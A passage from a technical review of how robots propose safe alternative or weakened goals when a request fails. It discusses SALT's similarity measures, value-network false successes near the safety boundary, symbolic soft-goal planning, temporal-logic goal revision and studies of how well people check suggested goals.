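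The questions in that study did not mention a purpose, and purpose is what SALT's pretrained methods neglected. *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) studied similarity under a stated condition. The same two sentences may score 5 out of 5 when the condition concerns one aspect and 1 when it concerns another. GPT-4o's scores had a rank correlation of 0.62 with carefully checked human scores (1 would be a perfect match), and the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's had 0.66. A small network trained for the task on a mixture of human and model scores reached 0.74. This supports Jeong and colleagues' view that training on similarity judgements helps, though the paper tested sentences instead of objects.

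Human scores are also imperfect. Zhang and colleagues checked 300 of the original scores and considered 69 inaccurate. Some disagreements arose because the condition was ambiguous. If the condition is the number of people in a scene, one rater may call scenes with two and three people similar because the numbers are close, while another calls them different because the numbers are unequal.

Images raise the same difficulty. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser et al., 2026) gives the example of pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model with fixed embeddings groups the canoe with the cart, but people who also see a picture of a deer group the dog with the cart. Born and colleagues let the context picture change how much weight the model gives to different aspects of the images, which improved its predictions of human choices by up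 to 15%. This helped with all six image models they tried, including those already adjusted to match human judgements.

*Aligned Machine* (2026) describes a public website of the same name that collects comparisons from visitors to test embeddings, and notes that embedding scores often disagree with human intuition. Together, these results make a plain text embedding a poor default for SALT and a language model a reasonable one when no personal data exist. None of this work tests whether a person would accept one object in place of another, a narrower question than whether the two are alike.

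### Is the closest safe goal the best suggestion?

The argument for proposing the closest safe goal has three premises. The first is that the person's request, together with anything else they have said, reveals what they want the object for. The second is that the similarity measure ranks other goals by how well they serve that purpose. The third is that the person would choose the highest-ranked goal that passes the safety check, so they need to see only that one.

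Requests often don't reveal their purpose. "Bring me the red mug" could come from someone who wants tea or someone who is collecting red dishes, and SALT can tell them apart only because the experimenters supplied the purpose as an input. A robot without that input would have to guess or ask. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether robot agents decline tasks they should not attempt. It includes a prompt that tells the robot not to invent a user's preferences and to stop when a request could refer to several things. By that standard, a robot that doesn't know the purpose should ask about it before looking for a substitute.

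A person may also want one particular object. Suppose two identical white mugs stand on the table and one of them contains the person's tea. A measure based on colour, shape and material gives a distance of zero between the mugs, even though the person wants only the one with the tea. *CarryOn* (2026) instructs its robot assistant never to substitute objects, on the grounds that nobody can undo an action on the wrong object, whereas the user can respond to a report that the object is missing. This is a strong objection to a robot that substitutes silently. It is a weaker objection to SALT, which waits for the person's consent, although someone who says yes without listening loses that protection.

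Even when the system has identified the right purpose, a distance may not reflect it, because several small differences can outweigh one decisive difference. Suppose someone wants to microwave soup and asks for a white ceramic bowl. A white metal bowl differs only in material, while a blue ceramic mug differs in colour and shape. If each difference counts as 1, the Euclidean distances are 1 and $\sqrt{2}$, so the metal bowl ranks first. SIRL could learn to give material a very large weight for this purpose, but a rule that removes metal objects before ranking is simpler.

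Substitution may also work in only one direction. A measuring jug can replace a drinking glass, but a glass can't replace the jug if the person needs exactly 200 millilitres. Euclidean distance, cosine similarity and SIRL all give the same number in both directions. Born and colleagues cite a 1977 finding by the psychologist Amos Tversky that people's similarity judgements are often asymmetric. A language model can in principle account for direction, but SALT's prompt covers only how closely items are related.

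The easiest premise to give up is that one option is enough. In the kitchen test, the right object was often second or third on the pretrained methods' lists, so a robot that offered three options would have included it much more often. A single proposal is quicker to consider, and the person can always reject it, but SALT's optimisation has no way to use that rejection to choose a better second proposal.

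### Why the closest goal may only just pass

Even a perfect similarity measure would leave a technical problem. If the value changes gradually with the goal and the request fails, the closest passing goal must have a value of exactly zero. If its value were −0.1, for example, one could move the goal slightly towards the request and keep its value below zero. The new goal would pass and be closer to the request, so the original could not have been the closest.

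The search therefore moves towards the boundary between approval and rejection, where a small error in the network can change the verdict. An error of 0.05 can get a failing goal approved if its true value is 0.03, but not if it is 0.2. If errors in both directions were equally common and goals were spread evenly around the boundary, about half of the goals with a predicted value of zero would fail. For the arm, the network approved almost half of the failing cases near the boundary.

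For the car, the closest of 100 random samples usually lies slightly beyond the boundary, but the margin may be only 0.03, which gives little protection.

The argument doesn't apply directly to the arm, because no goal lies between a red bowl and a brown one. The brown bowl may pass by a wide margin or a narrow one. A learned policy can also behave very differently for neighbouring goals, and then the value jumps from failure to clear success without passing through zero.

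### Why a wider search finds more false successes

Every additional candidate gives the network another chance to make a mistake. Suppose that no goal is safe, that the network wrongly passes each one 3% of the time, as it did for the car's failing cases on the grid, and that its errors are independent. The chance that at least one of 100 candidates passes is

$$1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 0.95$$

The program should ask the person for a new goal, but it would almost always propose something unsafe instead. The doubling makes this worse. After two doublings the program has tried 300 candidates, and the chance of a false success is 99.99%.

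False successes remain a problem when some goals are safe, because SALT takes the closest candidate that passes. If 60 unsafe candidates lie closer to the request than the nearest safe one, the network has an 84% chance of passing at least one of them, in which case the program never checks the safe goal. Candidates near the request are also the most likely to be unsafe, since the request itself has just failed.

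A short list of goals doesn't necessarily help. Close to the boundary, the network wrongly passes about 46% of failing cases. If the arm's two alternatives are both unsafe and that close, the network passes at least one of them 71% of the time.

These figures assume independent errors, which is unrealistic for neighbouring points on a line. The network receives almost the same input for (3, 1.50) and (3, 1.51), so if it is wrong about one, it is probably wrong about the other. One can get a rough idea of the effect by treating the 100 candidates as a smaller number of groups, with one shared verdict per group:

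| Independent groups among 100 candidates | Chance of at least one false success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 20 | 46% |
| 100 | 95% |

The true figure for SALT's car is unknown, because Jeong and colleagues measured errors on a grid and on random cases, not on the goals that the search selected. Correlated errors make a false success less likely in any one search but harder to notice when it happens. If the candidates fall in a region where the network is wrong, dozens of them may pass together, so the number that pass is not evidence that the region is safe. Repeating the request from the same position would probably produce another proposal from the same region.

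### Stricter thresholds and longer lists

One response is to use the stricter threshold from the previous section, $V \le -\delta$, which moves suggestions away from the boundary. Ignoring the discount, a threshold of −0.1 requires the car to stay at least 0.1 from every wall and to come within 0.39 of the goal's centre, instead of 0.5.

However, the threshold can't be tightened much. With the final discount, even a clear, straight drive of 6 units has a value of about −0.18, so a threshold of −0.2 would reject it. A stricter threshold also makes the suggestions less similar to the request, and the robot has to ask for a new goal more often.

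If none of 100 candidate goals is safe and errors are independent, keeping the chance of a false success at 5% would require an error rate of about 0.05% per candidate, a sixtieth of the 3% in the example. That is probably stricter than necessary when errors are correlated, but the error rate for individual goals isn't enough to determine how much stricter.

Engineers can avoid the question by testing the whole search. They draw a random starting state and a random request that the filter rejects, run the search with a fixed threshold, and simulate the goal it suggests. Each run counts as one trial, so Lin and Bansal's bound from the previous section applies to the share of suggestions that fail. That share already reflects the boundary effect, the number of candidates and the correlation between them. But the result holds only for the kind of states and requests in the test, and engineers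 would have to repeat the test after changing the similarity measure, because a different measure selects different goals.

A threshold treats every goal that passes as equally good. Suppose a person would accept the closest goal 90% of the time, and the robot would then succeed 80% of the time. The next goal is slightly less similar, so the person would accept it 85% of the time, but the robot would then succeed 98% of the time. The chance that a suggestion is accepted and succeeds is 72% for the closest goal and 83% for the other. Ranking goals by this chance would require estimates of both probabilities, and the reach-avoid value is not a probability. Simulated runs could provide an estimate of the probability of success, but they would take more computing.

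Offering several options helps when the system is unsure what the person wants, as long as the options differ. The three samples closest to (3, 2) might be (3, 1.49), (3, 1.48) and (3, 1.47), which are effectively the same suggestion. A better list for the car would contain one passing point on each side of the request, and a list for the arm might contain one object of the same shape and one of the same colour. The system could then also learn something about the person's purpose from their choice.

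A longer list does not make any option safer. About 17% of approved goals failed near the arm's boundary. If each option has that chance of failing and the person chooses by similarity alone, the chosen option still fails 17% of the time. People usually can't tell whether the gripper will miss a brown bowl, even if they can tell that the bowl will do for soup.

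## Weakening a goal in symbolic planning

A request often has several parts, and a robot that can't do all of them may still be able to do most. SALT can't partly fulfil a request in this way, because its goal is always a single object or point. Symbolic planners, an older family of programs, describe a goal as a list of conditions or a logical formula, and can weaken it by removing conditions without adding new ones.

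### Planning tasks and soft goals

A symbolic planner works with facts that are either true or false, such as "the drone is at the depot". Each action has preconditions, the facts that must be true beforehand, and effects, the facts that it makes true or false. A planning task consists of the facts, the actions, the initial state and the goal, which is a set of facts. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state in which every goal fact is true. An ordinary planner treats the goal as all or nothing, so if a person requests three deliveries and only two are possible, it reports failure.

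Soft goals relax this. Each soft goal $p$ has a value $u(p)$, and the utility of a plan $\pi$ is the total value of the goals it achieves minus the cost of its actions:

$$u(\pi) = \sum_{p \text{ achieved by } \pi} u(p) - c(\pi)$$

This seems to require a new kind of planner that chooses which goals to pursue as well as how to achieve them. Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, show that an ordinary planner that minimises cost is enough, provided one first rewrites the task. For each soft goal $p$ they add a bookkeeping fact $p'$ and make $p'$ compulsory. Two new actions can make it true:

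- collect($p$), which is free but requires $p$ to be true
- forgo($p$), which costs $u(p)$ and requires $p$ to be false

A further action, "end", must come after all the original actions and before any "collect" or "forgo" action. Otherwise, the robot could collect the value of a delivered parcel and then take the parcel away.

The cost of a rewritten plan is the cost of its ordinary actions plus the value of every goal it gives up:

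$$c(\pi') = c(\pi) + \sum_{p \text{ not achieved}} u(p) = \sum_{\text{all } p} u(p) - u(\pi)$$

In the rewritten plan, changing the goal is an action with a cost. Because the total value of all the goals is fixed, the rewritten plan with the lowest total cost has the highest utility.

The rewriting also works well in practice, although Keyder and Geffner had to fix the order of the accounting actions. With ten soft goals, those actions could otherwise come in more than three million orders, all with the same cost. On 180 competition problems, the best planner for the rewritten versions found optimal plans for 78, while the best specialised planner found them for 71 of the originals. In a second test, with planners that look for good plans without guaranteeing the best, an ordinary planner produced the best plan, or tied for it, in 97 of 110 problems, compared with 34 for the best specialised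 planner.

### Three deliveries on one battery

Suppose a person asks a drone to make three deliveries. Delivery A uses 4 units of battery and is worth 5, B uses 3 and is worth 4, and C uses 6 and is worth 6. The drone can safely use 8 units.

| Deliveries made | Battery used | Safe? | Value | Value given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | yes | 0 | 15 |
| B | 3 | yes | 4 | 11 |
| A | 4 | yes | 5 | 10 |
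| C | 6 | yes | 6 | 9 |
| A and B | 7 | yes | 9 | 6 |
| B and C | 9 | no | 10 | 5 |
| A and C | 10 | no | 11 | 4 |
| A, B and C | 13 | no | 15 | 0 |

A maximal achievable set is a safe set of deliveries to which the drone cannot add another. There are two, {A, B} and {C}. {A, B} has the higher value, and by choosing it the drone gives up only C.

A minimal conflict is a set of deliveries that the drone cannot make together, although it can make the rest if the person removes any one of them. The minimal conflicts here are {A, C} and {B, C}. A set of deliveries is achievable exactly when it contains no minimal conflict, so repairing the request means removing at least one delivery from each conflict. The person can remove C, which resolves both conflicts, or keep C and give up both A and B. Suggesting only "A and B" would not show the person this trade-off. User studies have examined whether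 such explanations help people.

The battery limit has to be a hard condition. If the planner only subtracted 1 from a plan's utility for each unit of battery used, {A, B} would have a utility of 9 − 7 = 2, and all three deliveries would also have 15 − 13 = 2. The planner might then choose all three, which need 13 units, although the drone can safely use only 8. To prevent this, designers can represent the remaining charge as facts, such as "8 units left" and "7 units left", and make sufficient charge a precondition of each delivery. The planner then cannot choose a plan that exceeds the limit, however valuable the deliveries are. The same objection applied earlier to adding up rewards and collision penalties.

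### When one goal changes the cost of another

Smith (2004), in *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning*, studied such choices for NASA, whose telescopes receive more requests than they can fulfil. In over-subscription planning, the planner lacks the time or resources to achieve every goal and must choose a subset. Schedulers often took goals in order of priority and added each one that still fitted. In the delivery example, this method would choose C, leave 2 units of battery unused and earn 6 instead of 9.

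The choice is harder when the resources needed for one goal depend on which other goals are pursued. In one of Smith's examples, a Mars rover has 8 units of energy and three possible tasks, which are to sample one rock, photograph that rock, and photograph another. From its starting point, the sample alone uses 7 units and either photograph alone uses 5. The rover can do both tasks at the first rock for 8 units, because it drives there only once. It can also take both photographs for 8, because the rocks are close together. Adding the separate figures would wrongly suggest that it can do only one of the three tasks.

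The deliveries could interact in the same way. If B and C were next door to each other and together used 7 units instead of 9, {B, C} would be achievable and worth 10, more than {A, B}. A planner therefore can't find the conflicts just by adding up the units each delivery uses on its own. In the worst case, it may have to consider every subset, and 20 deliveries have more than a million subsets.

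Smith simplifies the rover's problem to an orienteering problem, in which a traveller with a fixed amount of fuel tries to collect as many prizes as possible from a network of cities. The planner uses the solution to decide which goals to try and in what order, but still has to work out the details. In preliminary tests with up to 100 rocks, setting up and solving the simplified problem took at most 0.3 seconds. The average improvement over plans from a greedy strategy was typically 10% to 30%, though it disappeared when the rover had plenty of energy.

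Smith notes that a reward-based planner has to keep a record of which rewards it has already collected, and that each additional goal doubles the number of states. This record changes as the robot works, unlike SALT's constant goal, so the computation cannot treat each goal separately.

### Changing the situation instead

When no plan achieves the full goal, a planner can also look for a change in the situation that would make one possible. *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which a household robot in the living room is told to tidy the kitchen table, but the kitchen door is locked. The robot's "excuse" is that it could do the job if the door were unlocked. The paper considers weakening the goal but sets that approach aside, because ignoring part of a request does not usually explain why the whole request is impossible.

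An excuse can change facts in the initial state or add objects, such as a key. It can't change facts that contribute directly to the goal, which rules out "I could tidy the table if it were already tidy". An acceptable excuse contains no unnecessary changes, and a good excuse is an acceptable one that no deeper excuse explains.

Suppose the robot has to reach room 1, but door 1 is locked and its key is in room 2. Door 2 is also locked, and its key is in room 1. Unlocking door 1 would be an acceptable excuse but not a good one, because the robot could unlock that door itself if it could get into room 2. Unlocking door 2 would let the robot get the key to door 2, and having that key would let it unlock the door. The definition accepts both of these circular excuses as good. A perfect excuse is the good excuse with the lowest cost, given a cost for each change.

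Göbelbecker and colleagues find excuses by adding actions that alter the initial state and allowing them only before the first ordinary action. The soft-goal method instead puts its extra actions after the last ordinary one. In tests on benchmark tasks with missing facts or objects, a fast search usually found an excuse within seconds, except in one domain about storage. Finding the lowest-cost excuse took much longer. For one logistics task, the fast search found an excuse of cost 5.5 in about one second, while the optimal search took 29 minutes to find one of cost 4.5.

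For the deliveries, one excuse is that the drone could make all three if it had 13 usable units of battery. This is more helpful than a weaker goal if a charger is nearby, but useless otherwise.

In SALT's augmented state $(s, g)$, an excuse changes only the state, whereas SALT changes only the goal. The same value function could support a search for either change. If the red bowl fails from the arm's current position but passes from one slightly to the left, the person could learn that the bowl is not the problem. But a search over states, like one over goals, would also find places where the network is wrong.

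### Goals that describe a sequence

Temporal logic adds operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until", so it can express requests that a list of final facts cannot, such as "visit area 2, then area 3, then area 4, and return to area 1 without crossing area 2". A program can turn a temporal logic formula into a specification automaton, a machine whose states record the robot's progress on the request. Conditions on the transitions determine when the automaton can change state. The planner pairs the robot's state with the automaton's state and searches for a path through the pairs. Each pair is another augmented state, but here the goal part changes as the robot makes progress.

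Kim, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan (2014), in *On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata*, use the four-area request as an example. A robot with momentum can't follow a path exactly, so designers enlarge the areas it must avoid and shrink those it must visit. With these margins, the robot can no longer get from area 4 to area 1 while avoiding area 2, even though a person looking at the room would see a way through.

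The program then looks for the closest request that the robot can fulfil. Each condition in the automaton is made of literals, which are facts or their negations. For example, "in area 1 and not in area 2" contains two literals. A revision can delete literals but cannot add literals or transitions, and its distance from the original is the number of deletions. Finding the smallest revision is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

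Kim and colleagues therefore adapted Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. Their version always finds a workable revision if one exists, and in most of their tests it found the smallest. It can miss the smallest because each deletion counts only once per path, even if the path needs it at several points. In their counterexample, two routes to the same point each require two deletions. The algorithm keeps the route that deletes $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ and discards the one that deletes $\pi_1$ and $\pi_3$. The rest of the path requires deleting $\pi_3$ and $\pi_4$, so the route it kept needs four deletions in total, while the discarded one would have needed three.

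Counting deletions also treats every literal as equally important. Deleting "not in area 2" counts as one deletion whether area 2 contains a rug or an open stairwell. The designers would have to exclude safety conditions from revision, much as SALT changes the requested goal but keeps the requirement to avoid collisions.

Andrew (2025), in *Weakening Goals in Logical Specifications*, sets an explicit lower limit. The engineer specifies a desired property and a weaker, critical property that the system must satisfy in any case. If the desired property fails, the program searches for a property between the two. In his example, a drone should be able to land in high or low wind, but one of its four rotors has failed:

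$$(\text{high wind} \lor \text{low wind}) \rightarrow \text{can land}$$

A solver finds a counterexample in which the wind is high, not low, and the drone can't land. The program adds this case to those that the property allows, which leaves

$$\text{low wind} \rightarrow \text{can land}$$

The weakened property holds for the damaged drone, so the program stops. The damaged system allows every case the program added, so no stronger statement about wind and landing would have been true. The result is "closest" in this logical sense, which does not depend on weights or a count of deletions. The method may need up to $2^N$ rounds for $N$ variables, and so far it handles only formulas without temporal operators. Andrew plans to extend it to automata.

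Requests can also arrive while a robot is working. In *Incremental LTLf Synthesis*, De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues (2026) study an agent that receives a new goal partway through an old one. The new goal applies from the moment it arrives, but whether the agent achieves the old goal also depends on what it has already done. Their program stores an automaton for each goal and updates its state after every step. When a new goal arrives, the program builds an automaton for it, combines it with the stored ones and looks for a strategy that achieves every goal, whatever the environment does.

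The method finds such a strategy whenever one exists. If none exists, it detects the conflict, but De Giacomo and colleagues leave for future work how to choose which goal to drop. Meanwhile, the agent can continue with its old strategy, which still achieves the old goals, much as a reference governor can keep its last safe set-point.

The timing of a request can change which alternatives remain. Suppose the person first asks only for A and B, then adds C after the drone has delivered A. The drone has 4 usable units left, so it can still deliver B, but C needs 6 and is impossible even if the person gives up B. Before take-off, C alone would have been an option.

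Storing the automata saves a lot of time. In the simplest version of a plant-watering task, the program added all 30 goals within an hour, at an average of 9 seconds each. A program that rebuilt every automaton from scratch added 19, at an average of 155 seconds each. In a task with a nine-bit counter, neither program added any goals.

### Comparison with a learned goal filter

| Method | What it changes | Meaning of "closest" | Computation |
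|---|---|---|---|
| SALT | The requested object or point | Smallest distance under a similarity measure | Long training, then quick checks |
| Keyder and Geffner | The set of goals to achieve | Least value given up, plus the cost of actions | A planning search for each request |
| Göbelbecker and colleagues | The initial state | Cheapest set of changes | In the same complexity class as planning, if the number of new objects is limited |
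| Kim and colleagues | Conditions in a temporal goal | Fewest literals deleted | NP-complete, with a fast approximate method |
| Andrew | A logical property | Strongest weaker property that holds | Up to $2^N$ rounds |

A symbolic planner gives a stronger guarantee than SALT's network. When the planner accepts a goal, it has a plan whose steps anyone can check against the model, so there are no false successes within that model.

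But the symbolic model may be wrong. A typical action for lifting a bowl has the effect "the robot is holding the bowl", and leaves out the finger positions and approach angles that make SALT's arm miss. The value network learns from simulated runs of the policy, so it can pick up such failures where the simulator reproduces them.

A model can also make an achievable goal look impossible. Göbelbecker and colleagues built their method partly because a real household robot's camera sometimes failed to detect an object on a table, which left the planner without a plan. Weakening the goal would have hidden this fault, whereas an excuse such as "I could do this if there were a cup on the table" points to it.

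Designers could combine the approaches by making the value network's approval a precondition of each lift. This would give the planner more information about the arm, but the network's errors would also affect its plans. If each approved lift failed 17.4% of the time, as in SALT's sample near the boundary, and failures were independent, a plan with three lifts would succeed only about 56% of the time. The network would also have to evaluate the later lifts from predicted positions.

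Unlike SALT's network, a planner needs no training. It accepts any combination of facts that its model can express, including combinations nobody has requested before. However, it starts a new search for each request, which can take seconds or fail to finish.

Whether a change counts as weakening or substitution depends partly on how designers write the goal. If the goal is to hold "this red bowl", a brown bowl is a substitute. If the goal is to "hold something that is a bowl and is red", it can be weakened by dropping the colour condition, which allows a brown bowl, or the shape condition, which allows a red mug. Each option removes one condition, so counting deletions would give a tie. Soft goals can break the tie by giving the conditions weights that reflect the person's purpose. For drinking soup, being a bowl might be worth 5 and being red 1, while for sorting by colour the values would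 be reversed.

Some conditions should never be traded off against others, and designers can make these hard goals. For microwaving soup, a hard goal can require that the container is not metal. For someone who wants the mug with their tea in it, a hard goal can require that particular mug. A planner can't work out from the request alone which conditions should be hard or how much weight the others should get, so someone still has to decide.

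## How people check a suggested goal

In SALT, the person makes the final decision to accept or reject the suggested goal. Jeong and colleagues argue that this makes suggestions "human-verifiable", unlike corrected actions. In control engineering, verification usually means a proof or a computation. Verification in SALT is weaker, because it relies on a person's judgement of whether the suggested goal is acceptable.

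### Why a goal might be easier to check

The argument relies on the value network to predict whether the robot can achieve a goal safely, and on the person to decide whether that goal is acceptable. This seems sensible, because people usually can't tell that a gripper is going to miss a bowl, and the network has no information about whether a bowl is suitable for soup.

People also have much less to check in a suggested goal than in a filtered sequence of actions. The goal is a single name, such as "brown bowl". The arm's policy outputs seven numbers ten times a second, so a 50-second run contains 3,500 numbers, and an action filter might change any of them.

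This advantage depends on the goal having a name that people understand. A suggestion to drive to (3, 1.4) means little until someone sees the point on a map. Goals are plausibly easier to check than corrected actions, but Jeong and colleagues did not test this, because nobody in their experiments judged a corrected action.

The person's approval also doesn't protect against false successes. If the network is wrong about the brown bowl, the arm will drop it whether or not the person wanted the bowl. The check can only catch goals the person doesn't want, and only if they know what they are agreeing to.

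### SALT's acceptability study

Jeong and colleagues recruited 20 expert users from labs at their own universities, Carnegie Mellon and UC San Diego, to find out which alternatives people accept. The participants saw a table with a red mug, a brown bowl and a red bowl. For each of two purposes, drinking soup and sorting the kitchen by colour, they indicated which objects they would accept in place of a requested one. The researchers then ran SALT from 1,000 random starting states for each requested object and compared its output with the participants' answers.

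When SALT used SIRL or GPT-4o to measure similarity, its output agreed with people's answers in 70% to 100% of cases, depending on the request and the purpose. Agreement was much lower when it compared text embeddings, falling to 2.13% for soup and 10% for sorting by colour when the red bowl failed and SALT had to suggest something else. Only two other objects were on the table, and SALT apparently picked the wrong one almost every time, choosing the mug for soup and the brown bowl for colour.

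The range of 70% to 100% makes the suggestions look better than they may be, because it includes cases in which SALT approved the original request and suggested nothing. If $p$ is the share of starting states from which the request passes, and $a$ is the share of suggestions that people find acceptable, the score is

$$\text{score} = p + (1-p)\,a$$

If a request passes 70% of the time and only half of the suggestions are acceptable, the score is still 85%. The brown bowl passed from every starting state, so it scores 100% with any similarity measure, even a useless one. Jeong and colleagues also report results for only the cases in which SALT made a suggestion, which better measure the quality of the suggestions. In these results, straight-line distance did badly in most cases, while SIRL and GPT-4o did consistently better than the other two methods.

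No similarity measure could have done well when the request was the red mug and the purpose was soup. Seven participants (35%) wanted neither of the alternative bowls, so at most 65% of suggestions could be acceptable. A score of 70% or more was possible only because the mug itself passed from at least one starting state in seven. For the participants who wanted neither bowl, the right response was to report that the mug was out of reach and suggest nothing.

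Seven out of 20 is a rough estimate, and the true share among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 59%. Running SALT from 1,000 starting states makes the robot's side of the comparison precise, but the human side is still based on 20 people.

Unlike the test with kitchen objects, this study used real people's judgements, but the participants did not respond to live suggestions. They were given a purpose, looked at a scene and said what they would accept, and no robot acted on their answers. The score measures only acceptability, so an acceptable suggestion counts as a success even if the arm would have dropped the object. Jeong and colleagues name a rigorous user study as a next step.

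### What people accept along with the goal

Someone who accepts the brown bowl as the goal probably expects more than for it to be lifted. They may also expect it to arrive upright, with the mug still standing where it was. SALT's check for the arm covers neither expectation. For example, knocking over the mug on the way does not count as a failure.

*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) defines this gap for symbolic planners. A person states a set of facts $G_H$ as the goal but wants a larger set $G^*$. The stated goal is misaligned if the robot has some plan that achieves everything in $G_H$ but not everything in $G^*$.

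In one example, a person asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The stated goal contains one fact, "tea is made". The robot's shortest plan uses the low-quality leaves at the bottom of the cupboard. This fulfils the request, but the person wanted good leaves and didn't think to say so.

The program can find out more if the person also describes how they imagine the robot doing the task. Suppose they say that it should fetch a ladder, climb up to the good leaves and make the tea. The robot can't climb ladders, which the person doesn't know. The program therefore runs this plan in a model of what the person believes about the robot. In a simplified version, the expected end state contains four facts:

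- tea is made
- the tea contains good leaves
- the tea contains water
- the robot has used the ladder

Everything the person wants must be on this list, since they believe that the plan would satisfy them:

$$G_H \subseteq G^* \subseteq \text{expected end state}$$

The robot can achieve every fact except the last, so it only needs to know whether the person cares about the ladder. If they don't, a plan that achieves the other three facts will satisfy them, whichever of the three they care about.

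To decide what to ask first, the program treats detours as evidence. For each fact $f$, it finds the shortest plan, in the person's model, that makes tea and also achieves $f$. It then compares the length of that plan, $C_f$, with the length of the plan the person described, $C_H$:

$$P(f \in G^*) \propto e^{-\beta\,|C_H - C_f|}$$

Suppose the person's plan has six steps, tea with good leaves needs all six, and tea with any leaves needs three. With $\beta = 1$, "good leaves" gets a weight of 1 and "water" gets about 0.05. The low weight for water does no harm because the robot's tea will contain water anyway. In the tea example, Mechergui and Sreedharan's program, which only approximates the value of each question, asked 4.2 questions on average and never more than eight.

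The program has to ask about particular facts. A general question such as "Are you sure you only want tea?" would not help. People leave out water because they can't imagine tea without it, and asking them to think again doesn't change that.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on 25 benchmark problems. In 13 of them, the program didn't need to ask any questions, because the robot could achieve everything the person expected. In others it avoided few questions. In one logistics problem, for example, it asked about 10.8 of 12 facts on average. No people took part in the tests. Instead, they simulated a person's mistaken beliefs by deleting conditions and effects from the robot's model, and the simulated person answered every question correctly. The program also had access to that person's beliefs, which a real robot would have to learn or guess.

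Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2024), in *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, measure the size of such a mismatch. Goal state divergence is the set of facts that are true in only one of the two end states, expected or actual. If the robot makes tea with poor leaves, the divergence contains three facts: "good leaves", "poor leaves" and "used the ladder". If it gets the good leaves in some other way, the divergence contains only "used the ladder", and the person is happy.

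The number of facts is therefore a poor measure of how much a mismatch matters. In an example by Sikes and colleagues, a person asks a robot to water plants under heat lamps and expects it to use a watering pail. The robot uses a hose, the lamps shatter, and the greenhouse catches fire. A simple count gives the fire no more weight than the unused pail.

Usually nobody knows which plan the person has in mind, so Sikes and colleagues pair each plan the person might expect with each plan the robot might carry out, and compute the smallest and largest divergence over all the pairs. They then look for easy changes to the environment, such as removing the hose, that bring both numbers below chosen limits. If the largest possible divergence is zero, the robot's end state can't surprise the person.

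In her thesis, *Reducing Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, Sikes (2025) lists several sources of wrong expectations. The robot may have abilities the person doesn't know about, lack abilities they assume it has, or be in a different situation from the one they imagine. A SALT suggestion corrects the mistaken belief that the robot can lift the red bowl from where it is, but leaves the person's other beliefs about the robot unchanged.

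### Wishes that people don't think to mention

A person may also leave out part of what they want because they think it will happen anyway. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tourist who asks the way to an art museum. The tourist would also like to see the city centre, and expects to walk through it on the way because they don't know the city has a metro. The metro gets them to the museum, but they miss the centre.

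Tulli and colleagues call a state a bottleneck if every route to the goal passes through it. Their program finds the bottlenecks in the person's presumed model and treats each as something the person might want. If the robot can pass through all of them, it does so without asking. Otherwise, it asks as few questions as possible, starting with the bottlenecks that it can't reach at all. In simulated mazes with 64 cells, the program needed 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 for one that asked about every bottleneck.

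They also ran an online study in which 54 people compared two robots and chose which one they would buy. One robot asked about every possible location or action, and the other asked a single question about a critical bottleneck. The robot guided the participant to a museum in one scenario and made coffee in the other. In the coffee scenario, participants believed the robot couldn't open the fridge or the pantry, where the light roast was, so they assumed the coffee would be dark roast.

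Of the 54 participants, 37 (68.5%) chose the robot that asked one question. The preference was somewhat stronger for the museum, where the other robot asked 22 questions, than for the coffee, where it asked five. People may simply dislike long questionnaires. The study did not include a robot that asked one badly chosen question, or none, so it can't show that people cared which question the robot asked.

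Only 68.1% of participants' answers matched what the robot would do in its best plan, and almost nobody's answer matched for the questions about loading coffee beans. People can therefore agree to a goal while expecting the robot to achieve it quite differently from how it would, though this alone doesn't show that they would mind.

### How well people check rules

One way to help people predict how a robot will behave is to show them the rules it follows. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can check such rules when they are written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "stay out of this area until time 10". According to their review, 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 claimed that temporal logic is easy for people to interpret, but none had tested its specifications on anyone other than the papers' own authors.

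The 62 participants included members of the public and people from formal methods research groups. Each saw 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case had a starting position and a set of rules for the blue team's robot. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win and, if not, whether the rules allowed a losing plan or no plan at all. They saw the rules as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree, and earned more money for correct answers.

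On average, they were right in 45% of cases. Half of the cases were valid, so always answering "valid" would have been right about 50% of the time.

Participants tended to accept invalid rules, which is a dangerous error. They judged valid rules correctly more often than not, but were mostly wrong when the rules allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. They suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, although a valid set of rules has to exclude every losing plan.

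Participants preferred plain English to the other formats, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy. Those who knew formal methods did somewhat better, though the link was weak. The 13 most experienced participants were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

These results support SALT's division of labour, because they suggest that people are poor at judging whether a robot's behaviour will be safe. They don't show that people would be equally poor at judging a suggested object, such as a bowl. Checking a rule means thinking about every plan it allows, while checking a suggested object mostly means comparing two objects.

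But people could take the same shortcut in both tasks. Someone who hears "brown bowl" may picture one good way for the robot to fetch it and say yes. The person who wanted the plants watered made this mistake, since watering with a pail would have been fine.

Siu and colleagues propose three remedies to explore. People could choose the valid set of rules from several, so that they have to compare instead of just agreeing. They could see example runs alongside the rules, or get the rules in an equivalent form that is easier to use. An earlier study by Greenman and colleagues gives some indirect support for showing example runs. Its participants judged whether a single run obeyed a temporal logic formula, and were right more often than Siu's participants. However, they had training or experience in logic and chose between only two answers, which may explain the difference.

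### Explanations and counter-proposals

A person can make a better choice if they know what each option excludes. In the drone example, a person who is offered deliveries A and B may ask, "Why not C?", and can find the answer in the list of minimal conflicts.

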